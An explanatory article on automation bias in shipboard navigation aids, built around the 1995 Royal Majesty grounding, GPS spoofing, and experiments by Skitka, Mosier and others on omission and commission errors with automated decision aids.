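# Automation Bias in Shipboard Decision-Support Tools

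## How a bridge team uses its instruments, and what automation bias means

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits, but the problem can arise wherever a person makes a decision using facts or advice from a machine. On a ship's bridge, where the crew navigate, it takes two forms. An officer misses a danger because no alarm sounded, or follows wrong advice even though the view from the window or another instrument contradicts it. For decades, bridge equipment mostly supplied information and alarms. Some newer equipment also recommends a turn or a change of speed, which creates more opportunities for officers to follow wrong advice.

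### Who is on the bridge, and what they look at

The master commands the ship but cannot be on the bridge day and night, so an officer of the watch runs the navigation for most of a voyage. Under the international watchkeeping rules in *Principles to be observed in keeping a navigational watch*, reproduced by the US Coast Guard's National Maritime Center, this officer is the master's representative and has primary responsibility at all times for safe navigation and for obeying the collision regulations. A lookout watches and listens, and a helmsman steers when the autopilot does not. In ports and narrow channels, a pilot with local knowledge usually joins them. The lookout may have no other duty that could interfere with the task, and the helmsman does not count as a lookout except on small ships with a clear all-round view. But the rules let the officer act as sole lookout in daylight under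 certain conditions, so in open water the bridge team may be one person monitoring a row of screens.

Radar measures the distance and direction of whatever reflects its pulses. An automatic radar plotting aid (ARPA) tracks selected echoes over time and calculates each ship's course, its speed and how close it will pass. AIS, the Automatic Identification System, is a radio broadcast in which a ship transmits its name, size, position, course and speed. Radar and AIS look alike on a screen because both mark the other ship's position with a symbol, but the AIS symbol shows what the other ship reports rather than what one's own radar has measured. Its accuracy depends on the other ship's equipment, and a boat with no transmitter produces no AIS symbol.

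A ship's position normally comes from satellites. ECDIS, the Electronic Chart Display and Information System, plots it on an official digital chart and compares the charted depths ahead with safety limits that the officer has entered. Other equipment can use the same position. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, describe an integrated bridge of the 1990s on which one satellite receiver supplied both the autopilot, which held the ship to a planned track, and the maps on the radar screen. When that receiver lost its satellites, it changed to dead reckoning, advancing the last known position by the compass heading and the speed through the water. This estimate leaves out sideways drift from wind and current, so its error can grow for hours, as it did before the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* grounded in 1995. Lützhöft and Dekker also note that an integrated bridge gathers everything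 on a console at the front, so an officer can easily come to think of the chart table behind as a back-up.

Manoeuvre advisers also suggest changes of course or speed. Wärtsilä's Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring, for example, draws one or more suggestions on a screen when another ship breaches distance and time limits that the user has set. A few ships now carry assistants that use cameras to monitor the sea.

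An officer who checks a recommended manoeuvre against the radar plot may be comparing two results of the same calculation, made from the same data. *Autonomous Collision Avoidance at Sea* (Burmeister and Constapel, 2021) reviewed 48 publications from 2015 to 2020 on methods for choosing an avoiding manoeuvre. Most used the predicted closest approach of the two ships as the trigger. Of those that specified their sensors, most drew on AIS and radar, and only two referred to cameras. Only one allowed for uncertainty in detecting the other ship. These were research designs, and products on sale may differ.

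### One crossing encounter, worked through

Suppose a ship is heading due north at 12 knots. Its radar shows another ship 6.0 nautical miles away on the starboard (right-hand) bow, bearing 048°, or 4.5 miles to the east and 4.0 miles to the north. The other ship is steering due west at 16 knots. The officer wants to know the closest point of approach (CPA), meaning the smallest distance that will separate the ships if neither changes course or speed, and the time until then (TCPA).

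Seen from one's own deck, the other ship moves west at 16 knots and south at 12, a combined relative speed of 20 knots. If **r** is its relative position and **v** its relative velocity, then

TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|² = (4.5 × 16 + 4.0 × 12) / 20² = 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes.

By then the other ship will have crossed ahead and will be 0.3 miles to the west and 0.4 miles to the north. The distance between the two ships, the CPA, will be 0.5 miles.

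| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Range and bearing of the other ship | 6.0 miles, 048° | Measured by radar |
| Own heading and speed | 000°, 12 knots | Measured by compass and speed log |
| Other ship's course and speed | 270°, 16 knots | Calculated from successive echoes, or reported by the other ship over AIS |
| CPA and TCPA | 0.5 miles, 18 minutes | Calculated from the rows above |
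| Both ships hold course and speed for 18 minutes | – | Assumed |

In the last row, the other ship slows from 16 knots to 14 at the start, which reduces the CPA from half a mile to about 0.1 miles. That is roughly 200 metres, less than the length of a large container ship. Nobody on the first ship would notice a two-knot change by eye, and the radar figures would lag behind it because the plotting aid works from a series of past echoes.

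An older check needs no computer. If the compass bearing of an approaching ship stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two ships are on a collision course. In the original case, the bearing moves from 048° to 039° in twelve minutes. With the slower ship, it is still 047° by then, and the ship is just over two miles away.

Under the collision regulations (COLREGs), a vessel in a crossing must give way if the other is on its starboard side, so here one's own ship must give way. The other ship must "stand on", keeping its course and speed. An immediate 30° turn to starboard would increase the CPA to about 1.7 miles and take one's own ship behind the other. The bridge team can test such a turn beforehand with ARPA's trial-manoeuvre function.

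The calculation thus assumes that the other ship will do what the rules require of it, at least at first. Burmeister and Constapel divide an encounter into stages, and the assumption fits the rules less well as the encounter progresses. While the risk is still distant, both ships may manoeuvre as they please. Once risk exists, the give-way ship must act early and substantially. If it fails to, the stand-on ship may take avoiding action itself, and it must do so when the give-way ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. When the other ship is the one that must give way, the assumption is odd from the outset, because the display predicts that ship's movement as if it will not make the turn it is obliged to make.

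Two rules in the current text of *COLREG* (2026) affect how far an officer may rely on these figures. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", so that the crew can fully judge the situation and the risk of collision. Rule 7 forbids assumptions based on scanty information, "especially scanty radar information". It also requires the officer to assume a risk of collision if there is any doubt, or if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change. The rule adds that a changing bearing does not guarantee safety with a very large ship, a tow, or any vessel at close range.

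Rule 7 also requires officers to make proper use of a working radar, including long-range scanning and systematic plotting. An officer who ignores a good radar plot and relies on looking out of the window breaks the rule, as does one who relies on the plot alone.

### Two errors

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five studies of automated aids, distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias can lead to. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow an automated directive or warning without checking it against other information, or despite other information that contradicts it.

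*COLREG* warns that radar may not detect small vessels, ice and other floating objects at an adequate range. An officer who hears no alarm, does not look up, and runs down a fishing boat has made an omission error. An officer makes a commission error by accepting a recommended turn towards a ship that is plainly visible through the window, or by swerving for an alarm that a glance outside would have shown to be false.

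Skitka's definition of commission errors covers both failing to look at the contrary evidence and seeing it but giving the machine more weight. The two failures look the same to an observer, but a remedy for the first, such as a prompt to check, might do nothing for the second.

A second pair of terms describes behaviour without judging it. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) uses compliance for what operators do when an aid signals a problem, and reliance for what they do when it signals none. A watch officer who turns because the alarm sounded is complying, and one who carries on because it stayed quiet is relying. Misplaced compliance is a commission error and misplaced reliance is an omission error; otherwise, both are normal use of the equipment. Accident investigators tend to call either error "over-reliance".

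### What automation bias is not

Trust is an attitude that researchers measure by asking people about it, and their answers need not match what they do. Students in one of Skitka's studies believed that their monitoring aid was right about 82 per cent of the time. They underestimated its accuracy, which was 94 per cent, but still followed most of its wrong directives. A questionnaire in which officers say they are sceptical of their tools is therefore weak evidence that they will challenge a bad recommendation.

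Loss of skill develops more slowly than automation bias. A navigator who has not plotted a radar target by hand for ten years may have forgotten how, and will then struggle when the screen fails, even after checking every automated output during those years. Showing this loss requires testing the same people without the tool over years, whereas an afternoon in a simulator can reveal automation bias.

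Complacency, the concept closest to automation bias, is a failure to monitor in which the operator checks the automated instrument too seldom to catch its faults. Researchers long treated the two as separate subjects, until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both literatures together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias appears when a decision aid is imperfect, and it leads to both omission and commission errors. Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which can also affect teams.

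Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. Suppose an officer on the bridge has a radio call to answer, a position to log and six ships on the radar, and the collision alarm has been right all week. Shifting attention from the raw radar picture to the radio is sensible, and on most watches it does no harm, so the officer has no experience that would discourage it. Then the alarm misses a ship. The evidence was on the screen, but nobody was attending to it, and the result could equally be called complacency or an omission error. Commission errors fit this explanation less obviously, because a recommendation draws attention to itself. In that case, the officer attends to the advice but not to whatever would contradict it. Parasuraman and Manzey's model also includes the person, the situation and the properties of the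 automation as factors.

Human-factors researchers commonly distinguish four stages of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Radar, AIS and the satellite receiver gather information. ARPA analyses it by calculating a CPA from radar echoes, and ECDIS by comparing depths with safety limits. A manoeuvre adviser chooses an action, or at least proposes one, and an autopilot that follows a track carries it out. A single system can be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at another. Decision-support tools leave the decision to the person and do not automate the fourth stage.

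The stage at which a fault occurs affects how visible it is. The officer can see a bad recommendation on the screen and dispute it. A wrong position at the gathering stage carries through the analysis into the advice, so all the later displays can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

### Why a count of bad advice accepted is not enough

Following a tool is usually the right thing to do. Skitka's participants who had an aid missed more of the few events it did not signal than participants without one, but they did better over the whole session. If an adviser is right 94 times in 100, an officer who accepts all its advice makes six mistakes, while an officer who rejects it all accepts no wrong advice but also rejects 94 good recommendations. If a study counted only wrong advice accepted, the second officer would get a perfect score, and any display or training course that merely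 made people more suspicious would look like an improvement.

In an experiment by Dixon and his colleagues, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures, which occurred on half of 80 trials. One group had no aid, another had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right only 60 per cent of the time. The experimenters told these last two groups which way their alarm would err. One group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded falsely 32 times. The other group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

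Students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with 93 per cent of its true alarms and 35 per cent of its false ones. Those with the miss-prone aid made few omission errors, agreeing with its silence on only 5 per cent of the failures it missed. But when its silence was correct, they agreed only 82 per cent of the time and reported failures that had not happened on the rest of those trials.

Dixon and colleagues also computed d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells real events from non-events, regardless of how readily they say yes. It accounts for both missed events and false reports. The unaided students scored 3.03 and those with the perfect alarm scored 3.20, a difference that could be due to chance. The miss-prone group scored 2.61, which was not reliably below the unaided students' score. The false-alarm group scored 2.04, clearly worse than the unaided students.

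False alarms also took the students' attention away from their other task. In the false-alarm group, the alarm never missed a problem, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. They kept checking the gauge anyway, and did worse at the joystick task than the perfect-alarm group. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, found the same asymmetry. The accuracy of the alerts affected what people did when there was no alert, but the accuracy of the silences did not affect how people responded to alerts. An officer who gets many false collision alarms may well therefore check the screen more often when no alarm is sounding, which guards against omission errors but takes time from the rest of the watch.

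These percentages come from groups of about eight students using an alarm that was wrong two times in five, so they will not carry over to a ship's bridge. The method is still useful there. To tell whether mariners follow a tool too much, an experiment has to give them both good and bad advice and record what they do with each.

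## The grounding of the Royal Majesty, 1995

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran onto a sandbank about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. The sea was calm and visibility was at least 10 miles. The officers thought they were in a shipping lane about 17 miles further east. None of the 1,509 people on board was injured, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

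The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and determines their probable cause. Its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), lists the officers' over-reliance on automation first among the causes. Both forms of automation bias occurred on the voyage, as did simple failures to monitor. Researchers have argued ever since about whether terms like "over-reliance" explain any of what happened.

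### Thirty-three hours on a wrong position

The ship left its berth at St George's, Bermuda, at 12:03 on 9 June, bound for Boston, 677 miles away. The cable from its GPS antenna ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked, and someone had painted over it at least twice. At 12:52 the cable came far enough out of its connector to cut off the satellite signals to the GPS receiver. The signals returned at 13:09 for less than three minutes, then stopped permanently. The NTSB never established what had pulled the cable loose. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that someone lowering the flags after departure may have tripped over it.

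These times come from a printer at the back of the bridge that logged the course and speed supplied by the GPS receiver. From 13:11 it printed courses of 197° and 000° in turn, while the ship was steering 336°. It was still printing them when the ship reached Boston.

Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning and went on sending positions to the autopilot, which steered to keep those positions on the planned track. A wind from the east-northeast and the current it raised pushed the ship sideways, and the autopilot did not correct for it. When the master checked the displays on the second evening, they showed the ship within 200 metres of its track.

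The error was large in the end, but it grew slowly. From 12:52 on the first day to the grounding at 22:25 on the second is about 33.5 hours, so the average drift was

17 miles / 33.5 hours ≈ 0.5 knots.

A ship moving ahead at 14 knots and sideways at half a knot travels about 2° off its heading. In the hour between two positions on the chart, it drifts about 930 metres sideways. The open ocean has no landmarks to reveal the drift. The NTSB put the wind-driven current alone at 0.32 knots. Had that held for the whole passage, it would account for nearly 11 of the 17 miles, and wind on the ship's high sides would have added to the drift.

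The master required his officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour as a check on the automation, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, which also supplied the position on the screen. The chart therefore agreed with the screen, and even a faster drift would not have shown on it.

### What could have exposed the error

The table uses Skitka's definitions to divide the crew's failures roughly into omission and commission errors, a distinction the NTSB did not make. In most of the commission errors, an officer either took doubtful or contrary evidence as confirming the display or disregarded it because the display looked right.

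| Cue | Why it did not expose the error | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One-second chirp from the GPS receiver, 9 June | The receiver stood in the chart room, and the installer had not connected a louder external alarm | Omission error |
| The letters "DR" and "SOL" on the receiver, for over 33 hours | They were about one-sixth the size of the position digits, which were all the officers read | Failure to monitor |
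| Autopilot's position alarm | It compared two estimates made from the same data | Omission error |
| Loran-C, a separate radio position | The officers treated it as a back-up | Failure to monitor |
| Depth alarm | The crew had left it on its harbour setting | Omission error |
| BA buoy, 19:20 on 10 June | The chief officer probably mistook another buoy for it | Wrong confirmation |
| Yellow and red lights, from 20:30 | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports and did nothing | Commission error |
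| Radio calls from fishing boats, from 20:42 | The callers did not name the ship, and gave a position far from where the officer thought he was | Doubtful |
| BB buoy, due at about 21:20 | The second officer did not see it, but told the master he had | Wrong confirmation |
| Blue and white water ahead, after 22:10 | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing | Commission error |

"DR" stood for dead reckoning, and "SOL" meant that the receiver could not calculate a position from satellites. Because the equipment indicated its fault, missing those letters was a monitoring failure and not strictly an omission error.

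The officers depended most on the position alarm. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and compared it continuously with the position from the GPS receiver. If the two differed by more than 200 metres, a loud alarm sounded. If they agreed, the autopilot restarted its estimate from the receiver's position. This check is sensible as long as the receiver has a satellite signal. Once the receiver lost the signal, both estimates used the same compass and speed log, so they continued to agree however far the ship drifted.

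Earlier faults had given the crew a misleading idea of what a bad position looked like. Until February 1995, parts of the ship sometimes blocked the antenna's view of the satellites. When this happened, the position jumped about for a few minutes, along with the map on the radar screen, and the alarm usually sounded. The crew called this "chopping", and it largely stopped after the cruise line moved the antenna. Lützhöft and Dekker think the crew had come to believe that a stable map was accurate, and the map was very stable after the cable broke. The NTSB saw a pattern that Wiener and Curry had described in aircraft cockpits in 1980, in which people start to use a backup warning as their main source and stop looking at the indicator behind it.

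The autopilot could have caught the fault almost immediately, because the Raytheon receiver marked its data as invalid when it lost the satellites. But the autopilot, made by STN Atlas, did not read that mark. Its designers expected a failed GPS receiver to send blanks, stop sending, or repeat one position, but this one kept sending new positions under the identifying code for GPS. The industry's data standard had no agreed way for a GPS receiver to indicate that it had switched to dead reckoning, and the two companies had made different assumptions about this. The NTSB concluded that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read the mark.

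Loran-C, which calculated position from radio stations on land, showed the ship's true position after the grounding. The second officer said that he did not use it to check the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of its GPS position. That is hard to believe, because the ship, drifting at half a knot, would have been about 14 miles west-southwest of its GPS position by 17:00. The two receivers would have differed by about 17 minutes of longitude (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). Lützhöft and Dekker argue that an officer can hardly judge a position error from two rows of digits without plotting them. That may excuse missing a small gap early in the voyage, but a gap of 17 minutes is visible without plotting. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

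The depth alarm gave no warning because it was set to zero, the setting the crew used in port to stop it sounding constantly. At sea they normally set it to sound when less than 3 metres of water lay under the keel. The NTSB estimated that, at the normal setting, the alarm might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. He could also have pressed a button to display the depth on the main console.

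The chief officer mistook one buoy for another partly through bad luck. At about 18:45, he found a radar echo 7 miles away, at the time, distance and bearing at which he expected BA, the buoy at the southern entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The echo lay on top of the mark for BA on the radar map. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying the buoy by eye as it went past. When the master telephoned, the chief officer reported that the ship had passed BA, without mentioning that he had not identified it by eye. The buoy was probably AR, which marks a wreck 15 miles west-southwest of BA. The ship had by then drifted about the same distance in the same direction, so AR appeared on the radar where he expected BA.

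### The last two hours

When the second officer took over the watch at 20:00, the chief officer did not tell him how he had identified the buoy. Half an hour later a lookout reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket that are normally too far away to see from the traffic lanes. The second officer had reduced his radar range from 12 miles to 6, which kept Nantucket off the screen. Lützhöft and Dekker point out that reducing the range is normal practice near a coast because it makes nearby dangers easier to spot.

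Two fishing boats had noticed the ship as well. One of their crews called the "cruise boat" on channel 16, the distress and calling channel, and the two crews agreed in Portuguese that it was in the wrong place. The other boat then called twice more and gave the ship's position. The NTSB could not establish whether the second officer was listening, but thought it reasonable that he did not respond, since the calls conveyed no urgency and the position was about 17 miles from where he believed the ship was. Because he had the wrong position, the calls would have seemed meant for another ship.

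The second officer never sighted the next buoy in the lane, BB. The master's standing orders told officers to call him if they failed to sight a navigation mark when they expected it. When the master telephoned at about 21:45 to ask about BB, the second officer said that he had seen it, and he said so again when the master came to the bridge at 22:00. The second officer later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy".

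A few minutes after the master left, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, a sign of shallows. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the US Coast Guard, notes that a chart would have shown no shallow water at that point in the ship's lane. The ship passed through the patch, and at 22:20 it swerved. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the other radar at a range of 12 miles and saw Nantucket on it. He ordered hard right rudder, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

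### The probable cause, and two objections to it

The NTSB gave a probable cause in four parts:

- the watch officers' over-reliance on the automated features of the bridge system
- the failure of the owner, Majesty Cruise Line, to ensure that its officers had adequate training in those features and in what they meant for running the bridge team
- deficiencies in the design and implementation of the system, and in the procedures for operating it
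- the second officer's failure to act after several cues showed that the ship was off course.

It also listed as contributing factors the inadequate international standards for training officers on such ships and for designing, installing and testing the equipment.

The officers had little training on the integrated bridge, and none had served on a ship with one before. The second officer had joined six weeks earlier and learned the system on the job in three weeks, while also doing fire drills and maintenance. STN Atlas sold classroom and simulator courses, but the cruise line bought none and no regulation required it to. In its instructions, the manufacturer warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and proposed automating the supervision as the next stage of development.

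The NTSB is less clear about what the officers knew. They testified that they understood "SOL" and "DR" and had seen both before, yet the NTSB treats their ignorance of the dead-reckoning mode as evidence of poor training. Perhaps they knew what the abbreviations meant but not that the autopilot would keep steering by the estimated position.

In Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, former naval navigator Jim Austin criticizes the NTSB for concentrating on automation almost to the exclusion of basic navigation. He argues that the overriding cause was the failure to use all the available information, including depth, Loran-C and a longer radar range. His criticism fairly applies to the wording of the probable cause, which gives poor navigation only part of one sentence, but not to the analysis, where the NTSB says that good watchkeeping near land would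 have prevented the grounding despite the faulty position.

Lützhöft and Dekker argue that saying what the officers should have done does not explain what they did. They object to "over-reliance" because only someone who knows where the ship really was can reach that verdict. They start from the principle that people act reasonably given their knowledge, goals and limited attention at the time, and they distinguish data that was available from data that an officer could actually observe. "DR" was available for 33 hours, but to observe it an officer had to walk to the chart room, look past the large digits he had come for, and work out what two small letters implied for the ship. In their account, the officers did not overlook warnings, because the later cues did not look like warnings at the time either. Lookouts report everything, radar sometimes misses a buoy, and the master had just inspected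 the position without correcting it.

Lützhöft and Dekker's explanation is convincing for most of the voyage. The alarm was feeble, the back-up check could not work, and the one buoy that might have revealed the error seemed to confirm the map. The explanation is much less convincing after 21:20. The second officer knew that he had not seen BB, had orders for that situation, and told the master something false. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that, to him, reporting the buoy passed may have amounted to reporting that the ship had passed the buoy's position. That may well be right, but substituting the position on the screen for a sighting is exactly what automation bias means. Their explanation removes the suggestion that he was lazy but does not contradict the NTSB's description of his behaviour.

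In *A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident*, Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues (2003) took the facts from the NTSB report two at a time and asked whether one would have happened without the other. They traced the failed cross-checks to the depth alarm, the bridge electronics and the crew. Their list of facts includes the crew's decision that they were on course, but has no entry for over-reliance.

### Whether complacency explains anything

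In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) generalized the objection, with complacency as their main example. They called complacency a folk model, a common-sense idea in scientific use, and criticized such models on three grounds: they replace one label with another without breaking the problem into measurable parts, no evidence can prove them false, and people readily stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to study what operators do and put less weight on inferred states of mind.

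Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending three concepts that they said Dekker and his co-authors had dismissed: mental workload, trust in automation, and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on). They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and can distinguish them from performance. They also rejected the charge that the concepts were unfalsifiable. Parasuraman and Manzey addressed complacency, which was not one of the three, in their 2010 review.

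Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, argues that it is circular to blame an operator's loss of situation awareness on complacency when that loss is the evidence for the complacency. John Flach had pointed out this circularity in the 1990s. Dekker also worries about how the concept is used outside the laboratory, and describes a prosecution in which the Crown argued that an operator had lost situation awareness and was therefore criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, trace the problems of human factors to a habit of treating people as components of the systems they work in.

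Whether the charge of circularity holds depends on how one identifies complacency. In an experiment, a researcher can count how often people check an instrument before anything goes wrong and compare that with how often it needs checking. The comparison may show no complacency, so the idea can be refuted, and Parasuraman and colleagues are right that such concepts can be scientific. Experimenters have also demonstrated omission errors without appealing to states of mind, by comparing people with and without an aid.

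No one recorded how often the officers of the *Royal Majesty* checked their instruments. The NTSB inferred poor monitoring from testimony and from the officers' failure to notice the fault, and Dekker is right that "they were complacent" would add nothing to that. The claim that the officers used the display in place of other evidence has stronger support. The chief officer said he had seen no need to confirm the buoy because of what the displays showed, and the second officer made a similar remark about being "on track".

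### Jamming and spoofing

The receiver on the *Royal Majesty* detected its own fault, but deliberate interference can produce a wrong position without the receiver detecting a problem. Satellite signals are very faint by the time they reach a ship, so a transmitter can disrupt them by jamming or spoofing. Jamming drowns the signals in noise, so the receiver loses its position and can raise an alarm, much as it did when the cable failed. In spoofing, the transmitter sends counterfeit signals, and the receiver calculates a false position from them. It may mark that position as valid, with no alarm and nothing unusual on the display.

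Several of the NTSB's proposed remedies would not help against GPS spoofing. A continuous alarm, or an autopilot that checks for invalid data, works only if the receiver detects a problem. Comparison with dead reckoning would catch a sudden jump, but a gradual change could go undetected. If a spoofer moved the false position sideways at half a knot, the rate at which the *Royal Majesty* drifted, it would shift about 15 metres a minute and take 13 minutes to reach the 200-metre limit on that ship's alarm. But the gap would never build up, because the autopilot kept restarting its own estimate from the GPS position. Meanwhile, the autopilot would steer the real ship the opposite way to keep the false position on the track.

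The NTSB also wanted bridge systems to compare several independent position receivers. Two satellite receivers on the same ship may pick up the same counterfeit signal, so comparing them may not reveal the error. The United States switched off its Loran-C stations, a land-based alternative, in 2010. An officer can still use radar to measure the distance to a charted coast, take bearings of lights and buoys, and compare the depth with the chart. A spoofed ship may also broadcast its false position over AIS, so the error appears on other ships' screens.

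The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah in May 2025. Windward, a maritime-data company, attributed the grounding to GPS interference based on the track the ship had broadcast. Windward is not an official investigator, so interference is a suspected cause. A distorted track can show that a ship's position data was bad, but not what the officers could see on the radar or through the window, or whether they looked.

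## The experiments that separated missed warnings from wrong advice

Accident investigators must reconstruct what a crew could see and whether they looked at it, whereas experimenters can plant a fault, leave the contrary evidence in view, and count how many people act on that evidence. The first such experiments on automation bias used aircraft cockpits, and the earliest involved a damaged engine.

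### The wrong engine

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared a traditional paper emergency checklist with two electronic versions in a flight simulation where aircraft crews had to decide which of two engines to shut down. The automation pointed to one engine, and the ordinary engine instruments pointed to the other. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 75 per cent of the pilots with an automated checklist followed its wrong advice, while 25 per cent of those with a traditional checklist made the same error.

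A quarter of the pilots therefore went wrong without an automated checklist, so the automation can account only for the other 50 percentage points. Even that gap may be due to chance. Later writers repeat the two percentages without giving the number of crews, and percentages this round could come from groups as small as four. With four crews in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in the same direction, about one time in four.

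The experiment also compared crews who worked from the checklist with crews who worked from memory. Mosier and colleagues concluded that both memorized steps and a checklist that reports the state of the aircraft discourage crews from gathering information. Part of the problem, then, is having a ready-made answer, whether it comes from a computer or a well-practiced routine.

### What an imperfect aid gains and loses

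The 1992 experiment tested the effect of wrong advice. Researchers still had to compare people with and without an aid on the same events to find out whether an aid also makes people miss things. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports such a comparison with 80 students. The results also appear in Skitka's NASA report.

Each student sat at a screen divided into four. In one quarter, the student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took constant attention. Another quarter showed a map, and the student pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point. A third held four gauges, each with its own button to press if the needle entered a red zone. The needle returned to normal after ten seconds, so anyone who hadn't looked by then missed the event. For half the students, the last quarter displayed messages from an automated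 aid that identified events and the button to press for each. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always accurate.

There were 100 events in just over an hour. The aid gave no warning for six of them and a wrong directive for another six. Skitka's "94 per cent reliable" counts each kind of error separately. Counting both, the aid was right 88 per cent of the time.

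| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong directive | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The second and third rows are 100 per cent minus the average accuracy that Skitka reports. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, and students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. (The NASA report at one point gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but its own average works out at 59.) When the aid gave a wrong directive, students followed it 65 per cent of the time. Only one student followed none of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

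The people without the aid outperformed those with it on the twelve events where the aid failed, but not over the whole session. Skitka and colleagues report the result without this distinction in the summary of their published paper. The aid added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it got right and reduced them by about 0.52 for each one it got wrong. If the students had behaved the same way however accurate the aid was, the gains and losses would have cancelled out at about one failure in every five events. This calculation treats every event as equally important, which is reasonable for pressing buttons but not for steering ships, where missing a single vessel can outweigh many slightly better choices of turn.

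The students who had the aid were no more accurate at joystick tracking than the other group, and they found the session equally difficult. The students who made the most errors tended to agree that the aid made them more accurate and that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. For commission errors, those two correlations were 0.59 and 0.66. A questionnaire filled in afterwards cannot show whether these beliefs caused the errors, but it suggests that some students had left the monitoring to the aid despite the warning.

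### Whether people fail to look, or look and defer

In this task, an omission error is clearly a failure to look at the gauge, but a commission error might be either the same failure or a decision to believe the aid over the gauge.

Skitka tried to separate missed warnings from wrong advice by telling participants what both the computer and the gauges showed, so that they did not have to look for it. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft that had just made a loud bang and begun to smell of smoke. The computer reported a fire in one engine, and the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students chose between the engines 18 times, and each time the experimenters stated how often the computer and the gauges were right (50, 80 or 90 per cent) and whether the nearest airport was close or far. Overall, the students favoured neither source. They followed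 whichever was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. Individual students did lean one way or the other, and the most common patterns were following the computer in 12 of the 18 choices or the gauges in 12.

Another 69 students did a similar task with an imaginary car, whose computer told half of them to stop and half to drive on. They also showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people who make commission errors usually have not checked the other information.

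The conclusion is plausible, but the scenarios included the gauge readings and the percentage chance that each source was right, so the students didn't have to do most of an operator's work. Someone who weighs the evidence correctly under those conditions might still glance at a gauge with a normal reading in a noisy cockpit and assume it had failed.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person fails to consult contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows of that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as closer to negligence and the strong form as excessive deference. They also cite earlier work by Skitka's group that may reconcile the two explanations. Belief in the superior authority of computers strongly predicted compliance when the contrary data was easy to get, but vigilance mattered much more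 than belief when finding the data took effort. This suggests that showing the radar echo next to the recommendation would help a bridge officer who does not look for it, but would do less for one who thinks the computer knows better.

### Pilots who remembered a fire

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots, who, unlike students, have professional habits that might protect them. The pilots flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which screens have largely replaced dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators would help them recognize an engine fire. During the flight, the warning display falsely announced a fire, and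 nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recalls that some pilots also "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire and used them to justify the shutdown, although none of those indicators had been present. She calls this phantom memory and thinks experience can contribute to it by leading pilots to see what they expect.

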